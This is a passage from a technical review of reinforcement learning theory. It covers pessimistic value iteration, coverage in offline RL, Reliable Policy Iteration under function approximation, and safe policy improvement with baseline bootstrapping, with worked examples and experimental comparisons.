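Proposition 4.5 also shows why it isn't enough to lower the heuristic only in unfamiliar states, as Cheng and colleagues did in their appendix. Lowering h in one state lowers the backups of the states that lead to it. If the values of those earlier states stay the same, they may exceed their backups. The cash-or-wait heuristic with values 8 and 0 has this pattern. A pessimistic backup avoids the problem because it carries each reduction back to the earlier states.

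### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues' algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, applies these backups in a problem with a fixed number of steps H. It starts with a value of 0 after the last step and works backwards. At each step t it does the following:

1. It estimates the backup of the next step's values, V̂_{t+1}, from the logged transitions.
2. It subtracts the penalty Γ_t(s,a). If no reward is negative, it can also raise any negative result to 0. The outcome is Q_t(s,a).
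3. It sets the policy to the action with the largest Q_t(s,a), and V̂_t(s) to that largest value.

The penalties Γ_t(s,a) must be large enough that, with probability at least 1 − ξ, the estimated backup of V̂_{t+1} differs from the true backup by at most Γ_t(s,a) for all states, actions and steps at once. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states this condition, and *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the same condition for discounted problems.

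Whenever these confidence bounds hold, the estimated backup minus the penalty is at most the true backup, so Q_t ≤ BV̂_{t+1}. Raising negative results to 0 preserves this inequality because true backups are never negative here. If we count the current step as part of the state, this inequality is the condition of Proposition 4.5. The learned values are therefore improvable, and the learned policy's value is at least V̂_t(s) from every state at every step.

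In a discounted problem, h appears on both sides of the equation, so the algorithm repeats pessimistic backups until the values stop changing. If the penalties don't depend on h, this is the same as solving an estimated model with the reward for each state-action pair reduced by Γ(s,a), so the values converge. At convergence, Q = B̂h − Γ ≤ Bh, and Proposition 4.5 applies again.

The guarantee is now probabilistic. With ξ = 0.01, the procedure produces an improvable heuristic from at least 99 percent of the logs the same process could have generated. For the log the agent has, h is either improvable or not, and the agent cannot tell which without a model. When the bounds hold, they hold in every state, so the 1 percent refers to logs, not to states or episodes in which the policy fails.

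### What the log has to cover

The lower bound holds for any log, but it can be very low. To see how good the learned policy is, we also need the other half of the confidence bounds, which says that the estimated backups are not too low. Then Q ≥ Bh − 2Γ for every action. Since h(s) is the largest Q(s,a), an agent that follows any comparator policy π has a one-step gain of at most 2Γ at each step. The performance difference lemma adds up these gains:

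V^π(s) − V^{π'}(s) ≤ V^π(s) − h(s) ≤ 2 · E[ Σ γ^t Γ(s_t, a_t) ]

The expectation is over the paths of the comparator π, so only penalties along those paths matter. If the log contains plenty of data on one strong policy, the learned policy performs nearly as well as that policy, however little data there is on everything else.

The machine example shows the effect of different logs at γ = 0.9. Suppose the estimated backups are exact before the penalty, and actions missing from the log get the lowest possible value, −5. All three learned policies keep the machine when it is good. As before, each pair of numbers is for a good and a worn machine, in that order.

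| Log | Penalty on logged actions | h | Learned choice when worn | Learned policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A crew that keeps good machines and replaces worn ones | 0.1 | 4.34, 3.31 | replace | 5.34, 4.31 |
| A crew that never replaces | 0.1 | 2.45, 1.00 | keep | 3.45, 2.00 |
| A few tries of every action in both conditions | 0.5 | 0.34, −0.69 | replace | 5.34, 4.31 |

The log of the crew that replaces worn machines is enough to recover the optimal policy, even though it contains no data on the other two state-action pairs. The log of the crew that never replaces machines yields a policy as good as the crew's own. In the last row the policy is optimal, but the agent can only guarantee a value of 0.34 from a good machine, because a penalty of 0.5 per step adds up to 5 over the effective horizon.

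The heuristic in the second row is still useful to an agent that later gets a model or can interact with the machine. For a worn machine, the true backup of h is 1.10 for keeping and 1.71 for replacing. The greedy policy therefore replaces worn machines and earns 5.34 starting from a good one, even though the log contains no replacements. Cheng and colleagues propose using offline learning in this way, to supply heuristics for HuRL. When h is improvable, the bias bound includes only underestimates along the optimal policy's path, so they conclude that enough data on that path makes the bias nearly zero with high probability.

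Researchers usually measure coverage by C, the largest ratio between how often the comparator visits a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the log. If the comparator spends 10 percent of its time on a pair that makes up 1 percent of the log, C is at least 10. All-policy coverage requires this ratio to be bounded for every policy, while single-policy coverage requires it for just one. Che gives Go as an example where all-policy coverage is unrealistic, because almost every position is reachable under some policy. Data from human drivers may cover human driving well but little else.

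Putting Hoeffding's penalty into the bound above shows how C affects the amount of data needed. In a log of N transitions, the number of times each pair appears is at least N/C multiplied by the comparator's visit frequency for that pair. For a comparator that takes one action in each of S states, the loss is then at most proportional to √(CS/N), so doubling C doubles the data needed for the same accuracy. Steier (2025) surveys results from 2018 to 2025 in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* and finds that nearly all of them have this form. The number of samples is roughly the product of a coverage factor, a factor for the problem's complexity and a power of the horizon, divided by the square of the permitted error. Steier presents this as a reading aid, not a theorem.

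The constants matter too. With 10,000 samples per pair, the penalty for 10,000 pairs at once is 0.263 before rounding. If the comparator incurs this penalty at every step, the bound on the loss at γ = 0.9 is 2 × 0.263 × 10, or about 5.3, which is more than half the range of possible values. A million samples per pair would reduce the bound to 0.53.

When the comparator visits a pair missing from the log, C is infinite, and Steier notes that consistent improvement is then impossible without further assumptions. But C is a maximum, so it can overstate the problem. Suppose the comparator's expected discounted visits to missing pairs total 0.01. With the penalty capped at 10, those pairs add at most 2 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.2 to the loss. More data will not remove this 0.2, but the learned policy may still be good.

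The log can also cover a policy that nobody followed. If one crew never replaces machines and another replaces every machine, their combined log covers keeping good machines and replacing worn ones. The learned policy can then be better than either crew's policy. Che claims that no algorithm can outperform the behaviours in the data without further interaction. That claim is too strong for problems like this one, where the agent stores a separate value for each state-action pair.

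### Average reward and the data needed to recover

Pessimistic value iteration works poorly over very long horizons, because Hoeffding's penalty grows with the range of the values. The extreme case is a task without a discount, where the agent should maximise its average reward per step over unlimited time. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (Zurek, Zamir and Chen, 2025) replaces this task with a discounted problem whose effective horizon equals the total number of logged samples. With a million samples, γ is 0.999999 and values can reach a million, so a penalty proportional to their range would be useless.

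Their penalty depends instead on the variance of the next state's value and on the span of the values (the highest minus the lowest). Adding a constant to every value changes neither, so the penalty reflects only uncertainty about differences between the states' values, which can stay small even when the values are huge.

But a penalty based on the span can break the order property of backups. Suppose the log has 10,000 samples of an action, 1 percent of them lead to the state with the highest value, and the penalty is 0.03 times the span. Raising that state's value by 1 raises the average by 0.01 and the penalty by 0.03, so the pessimistic backup falls. Zurek and colleagues prevent this by clipping the highest values before computing the backup. In this example, clipping lowers those values to a level that at least 3 percent of the samples reach, so a state with only 1 percent of the samples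 can't increase the span by itself.

With the order property restored, the basic proof applies again. The learned Q equals its own pessimistic backup, which is at most its true backup, and the learned policy is greedy with respect to Q. Therefore, with high probability, the learned Q is at most the value of the learned policy at every state-action pair. This holds in the discounted problem, where the largest Q in each state also gives an improvable heuristic.

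The main theorem bounds the loss in average reward. It requires the log to contain, for every state s, at least mμ(s) samples of the optimal policy's action, plus a fixed number of extra samples. Here m measures the size of the log, and μ(s) is the fraction of time the optimal policy spends in s. The loss is then at most about √(S · span/m), where S is the number of states and the span is that of the optimal policy's relative values. Unlike bounds in earlier work, this one doesn't depend on the span of any other policy, and the algorithm doesn't need to know the span or m. Zurek and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches this rate when m is large.

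The extra samples are necessary because they cover states that the optimal policy leaves and never revisits. For example, consider two states, each with the actions "stay" and "leave". State 1 gives a reward of 1 per step and state 2 gives 0. Leaving succeeds with probability 1/m in state 1 and 1/T in state 2, where T may be much smaller than m. The optimal policy stays in state 1 and leaves state 2, so in the long run it spends all its time in state 1.

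Suppose the log contains m tries of each action in state 1 and T tries of each action in state 2. The chance that "leave" never succeeds in the log is about 37 percent in each state, or 14 percent for both. The two actions then look identical, and an agent that has to guess may leave state 1 and stay in state 2, earning an average of 0. Even a very large m doesn't help, because the agent can tolerate a small chance of leaving state 1 only if the log shows which action leads back. Zurek and colleagues show that about T² extra samples per state are enough, up to logarithmic factors, and that about T are not.

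These results assume a separate value for each state, known rewards and independent samples. They also require data from every state, including those the optimal policy rarely needs, and Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may be hard to meet in practice.

### Three kinds of lower bound

Other pessimistic methods prove that their estimate is a lower bound in a weaker sense. The bound may hold in every state, on average over some distribution of states, or only at the start of an episode. Only some of these bounds make h improvable.

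The cash-or-wait problem with the detour illustrates the differences. From A, the agent can cash for 1, wait to receive 10 at B, or take the detour to C for nothing. Let π' be the policy that waits, so V^{π'} is 9 at A, 10 at B and 0 at C, averaging 6.33. Every heuristic in the table is a lower bound on V^{π'} in the stated sense.

| What the method guarantees | h(A), h(B), h(C) | Improvable? | Greedy choice at A | Greedy policy earns from A |
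|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q ≤ Bh for every state and action | 5, 6, 0 | yes | wait | 9 |
| h ≤ V^{π'} in every state | 8, 0, 0 | no | cash | 1 |
| h ≤ V^{π'} on average over the three states | 5, 2, 10 | no | detour | 0 |
| h ≤ V^{π'} at A only | 5, 6, 20 | no | detour | 0 |

The method has to compare Q with the backup of h itself, as pessimistic value iteration does. Showing that h is at most the value of π' is not enough, even if this holds in every state. An agent that runs π' earns 9 from A in all four cases, so a weaker bound can still certify π', at least at the states where the bound applies. But an agent that uses h as a heuristic for further planning or learning loses the guarantee.

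**Conservative Q-Learning.** Kumar and colleagues introduced this widely used method in 2020. It evaluates a policy π by fitting Q to the estimated backups, while adding α times the average Q-value of actions drawn from a chosen distribution μ to the quantity it minimises. The update rule, as Che presents it, shows what kind of bound we can expect. Let β(a|s) be the frequency of action a in the log at state s. If the agent stores a separate value for each pair, the minimum is at

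Q(s,a) = estimated backup − α · μ(a|s)/β(a|s)

This is a pessimistic backup whose penalty is largest for actions that μ takes often but that rarely appear in the log. If α is large enough that the penalty is at least the estimation error for every state-action pair, the converged Q satisfies the condition of Proposition 4.5 with π' = π, so the average of Q over π's actions is improvable.

But the penalty depends on relative frequencies, not on the number of samples. Suppose μ takes an action 90 percent of the time, the log contains it 10 percent of the time, and α = 0.5. The penalty is 4.5 whether the log has 10 samples of the action or 10,000. For backups between 0 and 10, Hoeffding's penalty for a single pair would be 4.8 with 10 samples and 0.15 with 10,000. An α large enough for the rarest actions can therefore make the estimate far too low elsewhere.

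A milder version also subtracts α times the average Q-value of the logged actions from the quantity it minimises, which changes the penalty to α · (μ/β − 1). This is negative for actions that are more frequent in the log than under μ, so Q may exceed its backup there. With μ = π, however, the average penalty over π's actions is never negative. Proposition 4.5 requires only this, so h is still improvable if there are no estimation errors. If π is the policy that produced the log, the penalty is 0 and the estimate has no protection from sampling error.

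With a neural network, the update no longer sets each value separately. If the network can shift all its outputs by a constant, the original version of the update puts Q below its target by α on average over the log. Q can still be above its backup in individual states, so h may not be improvable. Che also points out that the update doesn't restrict Q to a region of small statistical error, as the algorithms with theoretical guarantees do, so the penalty can move the estimate far from the best fit.

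**Bellman-consistent pessimism** (Xie et al., 2021) considers all the functions in a given family that are roughly consistent with their own backups on the logged data, and evaluates a policy by the one with the lowest value at the start. If the policy's true value function is among these candidates, the estimate at the start can't exceed the true value. The chosen function may still be far too high in other states, because it is chosen only for its low value at the start.

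Li, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent*, explicitly assume this kind of bound. For any policy, the estimate's average over starting states may exceed the policy's true value by at most a small tolerance. They list Xie and colleagues' work among those that achieve this. In each round, the learner computes a pessimistic estimate f of the current policy's values, multiplies each action's probability by exp(η · f(s,a)), where η is a step size, and rescales the probabilities. After K rounds, it picks one of the K policies at random and follows it for the whole episode.

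Li and colleagues bound how much worse the learned policy can be than any comparator policy that the log covers well. Part of this loss comes from data-dependent errors in the pessimistic estimates, and the rest comes from running only K rounds. With values between 0 and 10, γ = 0.9 and an initial policy that chooses uniformly among ten actions, the second part is at most about 1.1 after 10,000 rounds. Their version of the bound depends on how far the comparator is from the initial policy instead of on the number of actions, so it also applies to continuous actions.

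The learned policy can therefore be safe and competitive even though the estimates behind it are not improvable. This difference is easy to miss because Cheng and colleagues use "Bellman-consistent pessimism" for the condition that Q ≤ Bh in every state and action, which makes h improvable, while the method of the same name guarantees a lower bound only at the start.

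## Keeping the lower bound under function approximation

Most of the methods so far store a separate value for each state or state-action pair. Large problems have too many states for this, so designers use function approximation, which represents values with functions from a limited family. In a linear family, the designer chooses a fixed set of features, and the agent learns one weight for each. The backup of a function in the family usually lies outside it, so the agent has to use a nearby function from the family instead, and that function may not be improvable.

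### How a limited family breaks policy iteration

In policy iteration, the agent repeatedly evaluates its current policy and switches to the policy that is greedy with respect to those values. The policy improvement theorem guarantees that the new policy is at least as good as the old one if the values are exact. An agent limited to a restricted family of value functions can only approximate them, and most methods look for the function in the family that is closest to the true values.

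A heuristic that fits V* more closely can still give a worse policy. In the machine example, the free-replacement heuristic differs from V* by 1.56 for a good machine and 1.90 for a worn one. The value of never replacing is further away, by 1.89 and 2.31, yet acting greedily on it is optimal, while acting greedily on the free-replacement heuristic is not. Bertsekas (2011), in *Approximate policy iteration*, calls the assumption that more accurate values give better policies reasonable but "by no means self-evident".

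Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, show how badly greedification can go under function approximation, using an example with only five states and no discounting. The agent's only choice is at A, where it goes left or right. Going left leads through B and D, with rewards of 0, 1 and −1. Going right leads through C and E, with rewards of 0, −1 and 3, so right is better by 2. The function family must give B and E one shared value, and C and D another. After each policy change, the agent fits these values to the states it now visits, which it can do exactly.

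| State | True value | Fit while going left | Fit while going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (next on the left) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C (next on the right) | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| D | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| E | 3 | 0 | 3 |

In both fits B has a higher value than C, so the greedy agent goes left whichever policy it starts with. The fit is perfect on the path the agent takes, but the values on the other path come entirely from the sharing. If we reverse the last two rewards on the left path, so that D is worth 1 and B is still worth 0, the agent changes direction after every fit.

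Bertsekas (2010) explains why such cycles are common in *Pathologies of Temporal Difference Methods in Approximate Dynamic Programming*. There are finitely many policies, and each fit determines the next policy, so the process must either settle on one policy or repeat a cycle. With exact values, it can only settle on an optimal policy. With a limited family, there may be no policy that is greedy on its own fitted values, in which case the process must cycle. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds that the policies in a cycle may all be poor, and there is often no way to check how far they are from optimal.

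Bertsekas's main practical evidence comes from Tetris. Policy iteration with a standard set of 22 features reached average scores of a few thousand, while a random search over the weights for the same features reached 600,000 to 900,000. The features could therefore represent much better policies than policy iteration found. Bertsekas suggests that oscillation is the likely cause, but the scores alone don't prove it. In *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, Gopalan and Thoppe (2022) report that Q-learning can similarly reach different policies on different runs, possibly even the worst one.

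Large neural networks may behave differently. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) examines how often a network's greedy actions change during training, and gives reasons to doubt that this kind of oscillation causes the changes. The networks tested should be able to represent any value function reasonably well, and those with more or wider layers changed their actions more.

Approximate policy iteration has only weak guarantees. If every evaluation is within δ of the true values in every state, the loss eventually falls to at most 2γδ/(1−γ)². If the policies also converge, the bound improves to 2γδ/(1−γ), the standard bound for greedy policies. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 1, the first bound is 19,800, a hundred times the second. *Approximate dynamic programming with (min,+) linear function approximation for Markov decision processes* (2014) points out that the usual linear fits control an average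 squared error, not the largest error, so they can't guarantee any particular δ.

### Reliable Policy Iteration

Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case*, change what the agent looks for when it evaluates a policy. Instead of the closest fit, their method, Reliable Policy Iteration (RPI), looks for a high lower bound. It uses a function f(s,a) that estimates the value of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy. The policy backup of such a function is

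(T_π f)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[f(s',a')], where π chooses a' in s'

Let f_k be the estimate and π_k the policy after k rounds. Each round has two steps:

1. **Evaluation.** Among the functions f in the family with T_{π_k} f ≥ f ≥ f_k for every state-action pair, the agent chooses the one farthest from f_k and calls it f_{k+1}.
2. **Improvement.** The new policy π_{k+1} takes, in every state, the action with the largest f_{k+1}(s,a).

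The left inequality is the condition Q ≤ Bh from Proposition 4.5, with f as Q and h as the average of f over the policy's actions. So h is improvable, and f never exceeds the policy's true action values Q^π. The right inequality keeps the estimates from falling.

Every candidate lies between f_k and the true values, so by choosing the function farthest from f_k, the agent moves up towards the true values. If it measures distance by a weighted sum of absolute differences, the candidate farthest from f_k is also the one closest to the true values. With a separate value for each pair, and a distance that counts every difference, the agent chooses the true values themselves and RPI becomes ordinary policy iteration.

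The policy stays fixed during evaluation because this greatly simplifies the constraint. In a linear family, T_π f ≥ f is a set of linear inequalities in the weights, one for each state-action pair. With the weighted sum as the distance, the evaluation step is a linear program, which standard software can solve. The condition Tf ≥ f can be satisfied with any choice of next actions, so its solutions form a union of sets, one for each policy. This union is generally not convex, so the average of two improvable heuristics may not be improvable. RPI searches one of these sets at a time and switches sets when it changes policy.

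### Why the estimates stay below the true values

RPI requires a starting pair with T_{π_0} f_0 ≥ f_0 and a closed family of functions, meaning one that contains the limit of every convergent sequence in it. The core of Theorem 3.1 then follows by induction, with T_{π_k} f_k ≥ f_k as the induction hypothesis.

1. The function f_k satisfies both constraints, so the agent always has at least one candidate.
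2. As in the proof of the basic guarantee, T_{π_k} f ≥ f implies f ≤ Q^{π_k}. All candidates therefore lie in a bounded range. Since the family is closed, one of them is the farthest from f_k.
3. The chosen function satisfies f_{k+1} ≥ f_k, so no estimate falls.
4. The new policy is greedy on f_{k+1}, which gives T_{π_{k+1}} f_{k+1} = T f_{k+1} ≥ T_{π_k} f_{k+1} ≥ f_{k+1}. The starting condition therefore holds again in the next round.
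5. By the argument in line 2, f_{k+1} is also at most Q^{π_{k+1}}, the true action values of the new policy.

The proof doesn't require the family to represent any policy's values accurately. A poor family gives low estimates, but it can't make them too high.

A designer can get a starting pair by lowering any first guess by a constant. If the guess exceeds its policy backup by at most ε, lowering it by ε/(1−γ) is enough, by the same argument as for violations of improvability. The family must allow this shift, and a linear family does if one of its features is always 1. The condition is older than RPI. Bertsekas notes that some forms of policy iteration that update one state at a time need the same kind of starting pair, even when they store a separate value for every state.

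Eshwar and colleagues claim too much when they describe RPI as the first version of policy iteration whose estimates never fall under function approximation, because Bertsekas had already proved a similar result for aggregation. Aggregation gives each group of states a value based on a fixed average of its members' backups. The weights are never negative and don't depend on the policy, so averaging preserves the order property of backups. But aggregation restricts the family, and its estimates can exceed the true values. In the five-state example, equal weights give B and E a value of 2 and C and D a value of 0. The agent goes left, expecting 2, and earns 0. RPI works with any closed family, and its estimates never exceed the true values.

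### What the guarantee leaves out

RPI doesn't guarantee that each policy is better than the last. Suppose the agent in the same example starts with the policy of going right, which earns 2, and with low estimates of −3 for B and E and −4 for C and D. Its estimate guarantees a value of at least −4 at A. In the next evaluation, the estimates for C and D can rise only to −1, because D's true value is −1, while those for B and E can rise to 0. Going left now looks better, so the agent switches, and its true value falls from 2 to 0.

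In the same round, the lower bound at A rises from −4 to 0. The agent's new policy earns exactly what the estimate guarantees, but it is the worse of the two policies, and RPI never switches to the better one. RPI prevents overestimates, but the limits of the function family can still keep it from finding a better action.

Since the estimates rise and can't exceed the optimal values, they converge to some function f_∞. A policy that acts greedily on f_∞ loses at most c/(1−γ) relative to the optimal policy, where c is the largest amount by which a backup exceeds f_∞. This is the earlier bound based on one-step gains, applied to action values. Under mild conditions, the theorem shows that f_∞ equals its backup for at least one state-action pair, but it doesn't bound the gap elsewhere, so c may be large.

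RPI can also stop improving its estimates early. Eshwar and colleagues illustrate this with two identical starting states and γ = 0.9. In each, the agent can "stay" for a reward of −1 per step, or "jump" for a reward of −2 to a final state with a reward of −10 per step forever. The true values are −10 for staying, −92 for jumping and −100 for the final state. The function family has one parameter, p, and assigns p to staying and 2p + 15 to both jumping and the final state.

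An ordinary fit to the policy that always stays sets p = −10, which is exactly right for the actions the agent takes. But this gives jumping a value of −5, so the greedy agent jumps and its value drops from −10 to −92. RPI starts at p = −57.5, with values of −57.5 for staying and −100 for the rest. Since the final state is worth only −100, any higher p would violate the constraint, and any lower p would reduce the estimates. RPI therefore never changes p, and the agent keeps staying, which is optimal.

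Eshwar and colleagues argue that this stagnation is not a limitation, because it prevents harmful updates. In their example the agent loses nothing, although its estimate for staying remains 47.5 too low. In the left-or-right example, however, RPI stops at the worse policy. The jump example also depends on an unusually rigid family. The paper gives the family two weights but holds the second at 1 in the calculation. If that weight could vary, RPI could raise the value of staying to −10 and leave the other values at −100.

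### Mixing the old and greedy policies

Conservative policy iteration (CPI), which Kakade and Langford introduced in 2002, moves only part of the way towards the greedy policy. The agent takes the greedy action with probability α and otherwise follows its old policy. A small α limits how much the agent's behaviour changes, and therefore how far it moves into states where its estimates may be poor. Eshwar and colleagues trace two popular deep learning methods, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and PPO, back to CPI. They note that CPI's guarantees need accurate values for essentially every state-action pair, which function approximation rarely provides.

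Another difficulty is that some guarantees depend on the largest policy change in any state. Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, points out that an agent can't estimate this efficiently from samples, and derives a bound that uses an average change instead.

Conservative RPI (CRPI) keeps RPI's evaluation step and replaces the greedy update with a mixture. The basic guarantee survives for any α. If both policies satisfy T_π f ≥ f for the same f, so does their mixture, because its backup is the average of their two backups. CRPI chooses α to maximise a lower bound on how much the new policy earns above f. In its simpler form, the bound is

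gain over f ≥ α · γA/(1−γ) − α² · γ²DR/(2(1−γ)²) + slack

Here A is the average estimated advantage of the greedy policy's actions over the old policy's. D measures how much the two policies differ, on a scale from 0 to 2, and R is the range of the estimated advantage across state-action pairs. The slack is the average of T_π f − f at the start. It is never negative, and when f is exact it is zero and the bound matches the one from earlier work with exact values. The α² term accounts for the new policy visiting different states from the old one.

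With γ = 0.9, A = 0.5, D = 2 and R = 1, the best α is about 0.028, and the formula guarantees a gain of 0.06 plus the slack. At α = 1 it gives −76.5 plus the slack, even though Theorem 3.1 shows that the fully greedy policy earns at least f. So the agent doesn't need to mix policies to earn at least f. With mixing, the formula can also guarantee a positive gain, but that gain may be tiny.

The gain is also relative to f, not to the old policy's true value. If f is 3 below that value, a guaranteed gain of 0.06 over f means the new policy can still be 2.94 worse than the old one. Eshwar and colleagues acknowledge that they compare with f because the agent doesn't know the true value.

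They also prove that CRPI's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/k, down to a level that depends on how closely the family can approximate the true values from below. This result uses a different rule for α and assumes, among other things, that every policy along the way keeps visiting all the state-action pairs that the optimal policy visits. The constants are so large that, with γ = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1, and at least 1 percent of visits going to each of those pairs, the bound falls below 10, the largest possible value, only after about 29 million rounds, and only if the estimates are within about 0.0000003 of the true values.

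### Experiments with a known model

Eshwar and colleagues compared RPI and CRPI with CPI, USPI, and AMPI-Q. USPI also makes cautious updates. AMPI-Q fits each new estimate to backups of the previous one.

In their inventory task, a shop holds up to 49 items and decides each day how many more to order. Items cost 5 and sell for 10, each unsold item costs 1 to hold, and demand is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 49. The discount factor is 0.9. The linear family has only 75 features for 2,500 state-action pairs, and the features take random values between 1 and 5.

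Over 100 random seeds, RPI had the best average performance, both during training and in the final policy. CPI and USPI often estimated their own policies' values very closely, but those policies were worse. This supports the claim that a reliable lower bound can be more useful than a close fit. AMPI-Q's estimates tended to be too high, sometimes exceeding the optimal value. CRPI was competitive and beat RPI in some runs, but its results varied more.

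The chain-walk task has 50 states in a row. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise. The agent gets a reward of 1 only when it enters one of two states, each a quarter of the way from an end. The family has 90 random features for 100 state-action pairs. RPI again did best on average, with CRPI close behind, while CPI learned very slowly. These results don't support the claim in the paper's introduction that CRPI often finds better final policies on this task.

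Performance on the chain depended heavily on the features. Eshwar and colleagues drew ten sets of random features, ran each method with 25 seeds on each set, and reported results for the best-performing set. A designer who tries only one set may therefore get worse results.

### Neural networks and penalties

An agent that uses a neural network can't check the constraint for every state-action pair, and without a model it can't compute the true backups. An agent that used logged data could subtract penalties for scarce data, but Eshwar and colleagues took the simpler approach of modifying DDPG, a deep learning algorithm for continuous actions. In DDPG, one network, the critic, estimates values and another chooses actions. The critic is trained to reduce the squared difference between its value and a backup computed from one sampled transition. The RPI version adds a penalty of λ times any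 amount by which the value exceeds that backup.

During training, the algorithm doubles λ if fewer than 75 percent of recent samples satisfy the constraint and halves it otherwise, so up to a quarter of the samples can violate the constraint without raising λ. The algorithm also drops the requirement that estimates never fall. Theorem 3.1 therefore no longer applies, though the penalty still discourages overestimates.

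They tested this version on five simulated MuJoCo robot tasks, with five seeds per task. The two methods performed similarly on Swimmer. The table gives the average and standard deviation of final performance on the other four.

| Task | DDPG | RPI version |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 257.6 ± 9.7 | 270.9 ± 2.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 564.8 ± 64.7 | 632.0 ± 50.4 |
| Walker2d | 200.3 ± 34.1 | 319.9 ± 17.1 |
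| Ant | 182.8 ± 7.6 | 208.2 ± 73.5 |

The improvement on Walker2d is large compared with the variation between seeds. On Ant the average rose by 25.4, but the RPI version's standard deviation was 73.5, so five seeds aren't enough to establish an improvement there.

The critic's estimates mostly stayed below the measured returns, though some exceeded them early in training, while DDPG often overestimated. But this comparison covers only the start of each episode, averaged over 25 episodes, so it doesn't show that the critic is improvable.

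Eshwar, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Policy Iteration*, tested whether the method depends on the size of the network. They used two tasks in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, ten seeds per setting and a different training rule. This rule pushes the critic's values up, but penalises values above the sampled backup or below a fixed minimum. (Their summary of the theory prints one inequality backwards, which would put the estimates above the true values.)

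On CartPole, a task with discrete actions, the experiments compared an RPI version of DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) with standard DQN, Double DQN and PPO. The highest possible score is about 99.3.

| Neurons per layer | RPI version | PPO | DQN | Double DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.4 | 89.8 | 42.4 | 21.6 |
| 32 | 99.0 | 96.4 | 52.3 | 57.7 |
| 256 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 75.0 | 70.8 |

With the smallest networks, DQN and Double DQN learned a reasonable policy and then lost more than half of their peak performance. The RPI version avoided this drop, as one would expect from the theory, but so did PPO, which has no such lower bound.

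On Inverted Pendulum, which has continuous actions, the RPI version first solved the task after 9,000 to 19,000 steps, depending on network size. TD3, another deep learning algorithm, took 26,000 to 42,000 steps. However, TD3's final score averaged 100.0 at every network size, while the RPI version's final scores ranged from 94.6 to 100.0. TD3's critic estimates also stayed below the measured returns, so low estimates alone don't explain why the RPI version learned faster. PPO did worst, but its settings were tuned at a discount of 0.999, while the comparison used 0.99.

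Mukherjee and his co-authors also halved and doubled gravity, the cart's mass and the pole's mass, without retuning the methods. The RPI versions kept their advantages over DQN on CartPole and still learned faster than TD3 on Inverted Pendulum. But every method was fairly stable under these changes, so the tests did little to distinguish the reliable methods from the rest.

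## Improving on an existing policy rather than on a heuristic

An improvable heuristic h guarantees that the greedy policy earns at least h. However, the owner of a working system usually wants to know whether a new policy will earn at least as much as the current one. In the cash-or-wait problem, the improvable heuristic with h(A) = 1 and h(B) = 0 guarantees only the 1 that the greedy agent earns by cashing. If the existing policy, or baseline, always waits and earns 9, switching to the greedy policy loses 8 even though the guarantee holds.

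A pessimistic agent can learn this heuristic from the existing policy's log. Suppose the agent knows the reward for cashing, and the log contains a single trip to B. Hoeffding's penalty for one sample is larger than the range of values, so pessimistic value iteration sets h(B) to 0 and the agent cashes. The agent is guaranteed to do at least as well as h, but not necessarily as well as the policy that produced the data.

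If an improvable h is d below the baseline's value at the starting state, the greedy policy does at most d worse than the baseline there. If h equals the baseline's value, the greedy policy does at least as well as the baseline. In the example, d is 8, so the full loss is within the bound.

### The safe policy improvement problem

In the offline version of this problem, the agent has a baseline policy π_b and a log collected with it, but no model. It has to produce a policy π such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

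V^π(s₀) ≥ V^{π_b}(s₀) − ζ

Here s₀ is the starting state and ζ is the loss the owner will accept. The comparison applies only at s₀, so the new policy may be worse from other states. Returning the baseline satisfies the condition with ζ = 0, so the problem doesn't require any improvement, despite its name. A useful algorithm also has to find better policies when the data support them.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) gives examples where a bad update would do lasting damage. A company may run the policy on many separate devices that it can't patch quickly, and in crop management or clinical tests the results may take years to appear.

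The simplest method estimates a model from the averages in the log and finds the best policy for that model. Using an earlier result, Laroche and his co-authors show that this is safe if every state-action pair appears in the log at least N times, where

N = 8V_max² / (ζ²(1−γ)²) · ln(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ)

V_max bounds the size of any value, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For a grid with 25 states and 4 actions, with V_max = 1, γ = 0.95 and δ = ζ = 0.1, N is about 8 million. A baseline that rarely takes some actions will not produce such a log.

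### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), the method that Laroche and colleagues propose, drops the requirement that every pair has enough data. It has three steps:

1. Choose a threshold N, and mark every state-action pair that appears fewer than N times as uncertain.
2. Estimate a model from the log.
3. Among the policies that take every uncertain action with exactly the baseline's probability, find the one with the highest value in the estimated model.

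Suppose the baseline takes three actions in some state with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the log contains them 200, 15 and 40 times, and N = 30. Only the second action is uncertain, so it keeps its probability of 0.3. The remaining 0.7 goes to whichever of the other two has the higher estimated value. If the first is estimated at 4 and the third at 6, the third action's probability rises to 0.7 and the first's falls to 0.

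The table compares SPIBB with unrestricted optimisation of the estimated model and with a variant that may lower the probability of an uncertain action but not raise it. Each entry lists the probabilities of the three actions.

| Estimate for the second action | Unrestricted | SPIBB | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.3, 0.7 | 0, 0.3, 0.7 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0.3, 0.7 | 0, 0, 1 |

With an estimate of 9, the unrestricted agent relies entirely on 15 samples. SPIBB does not use the estimate in either row. If no pair in the log reaches the threshold, SPIBB returns the baseline unchanged.

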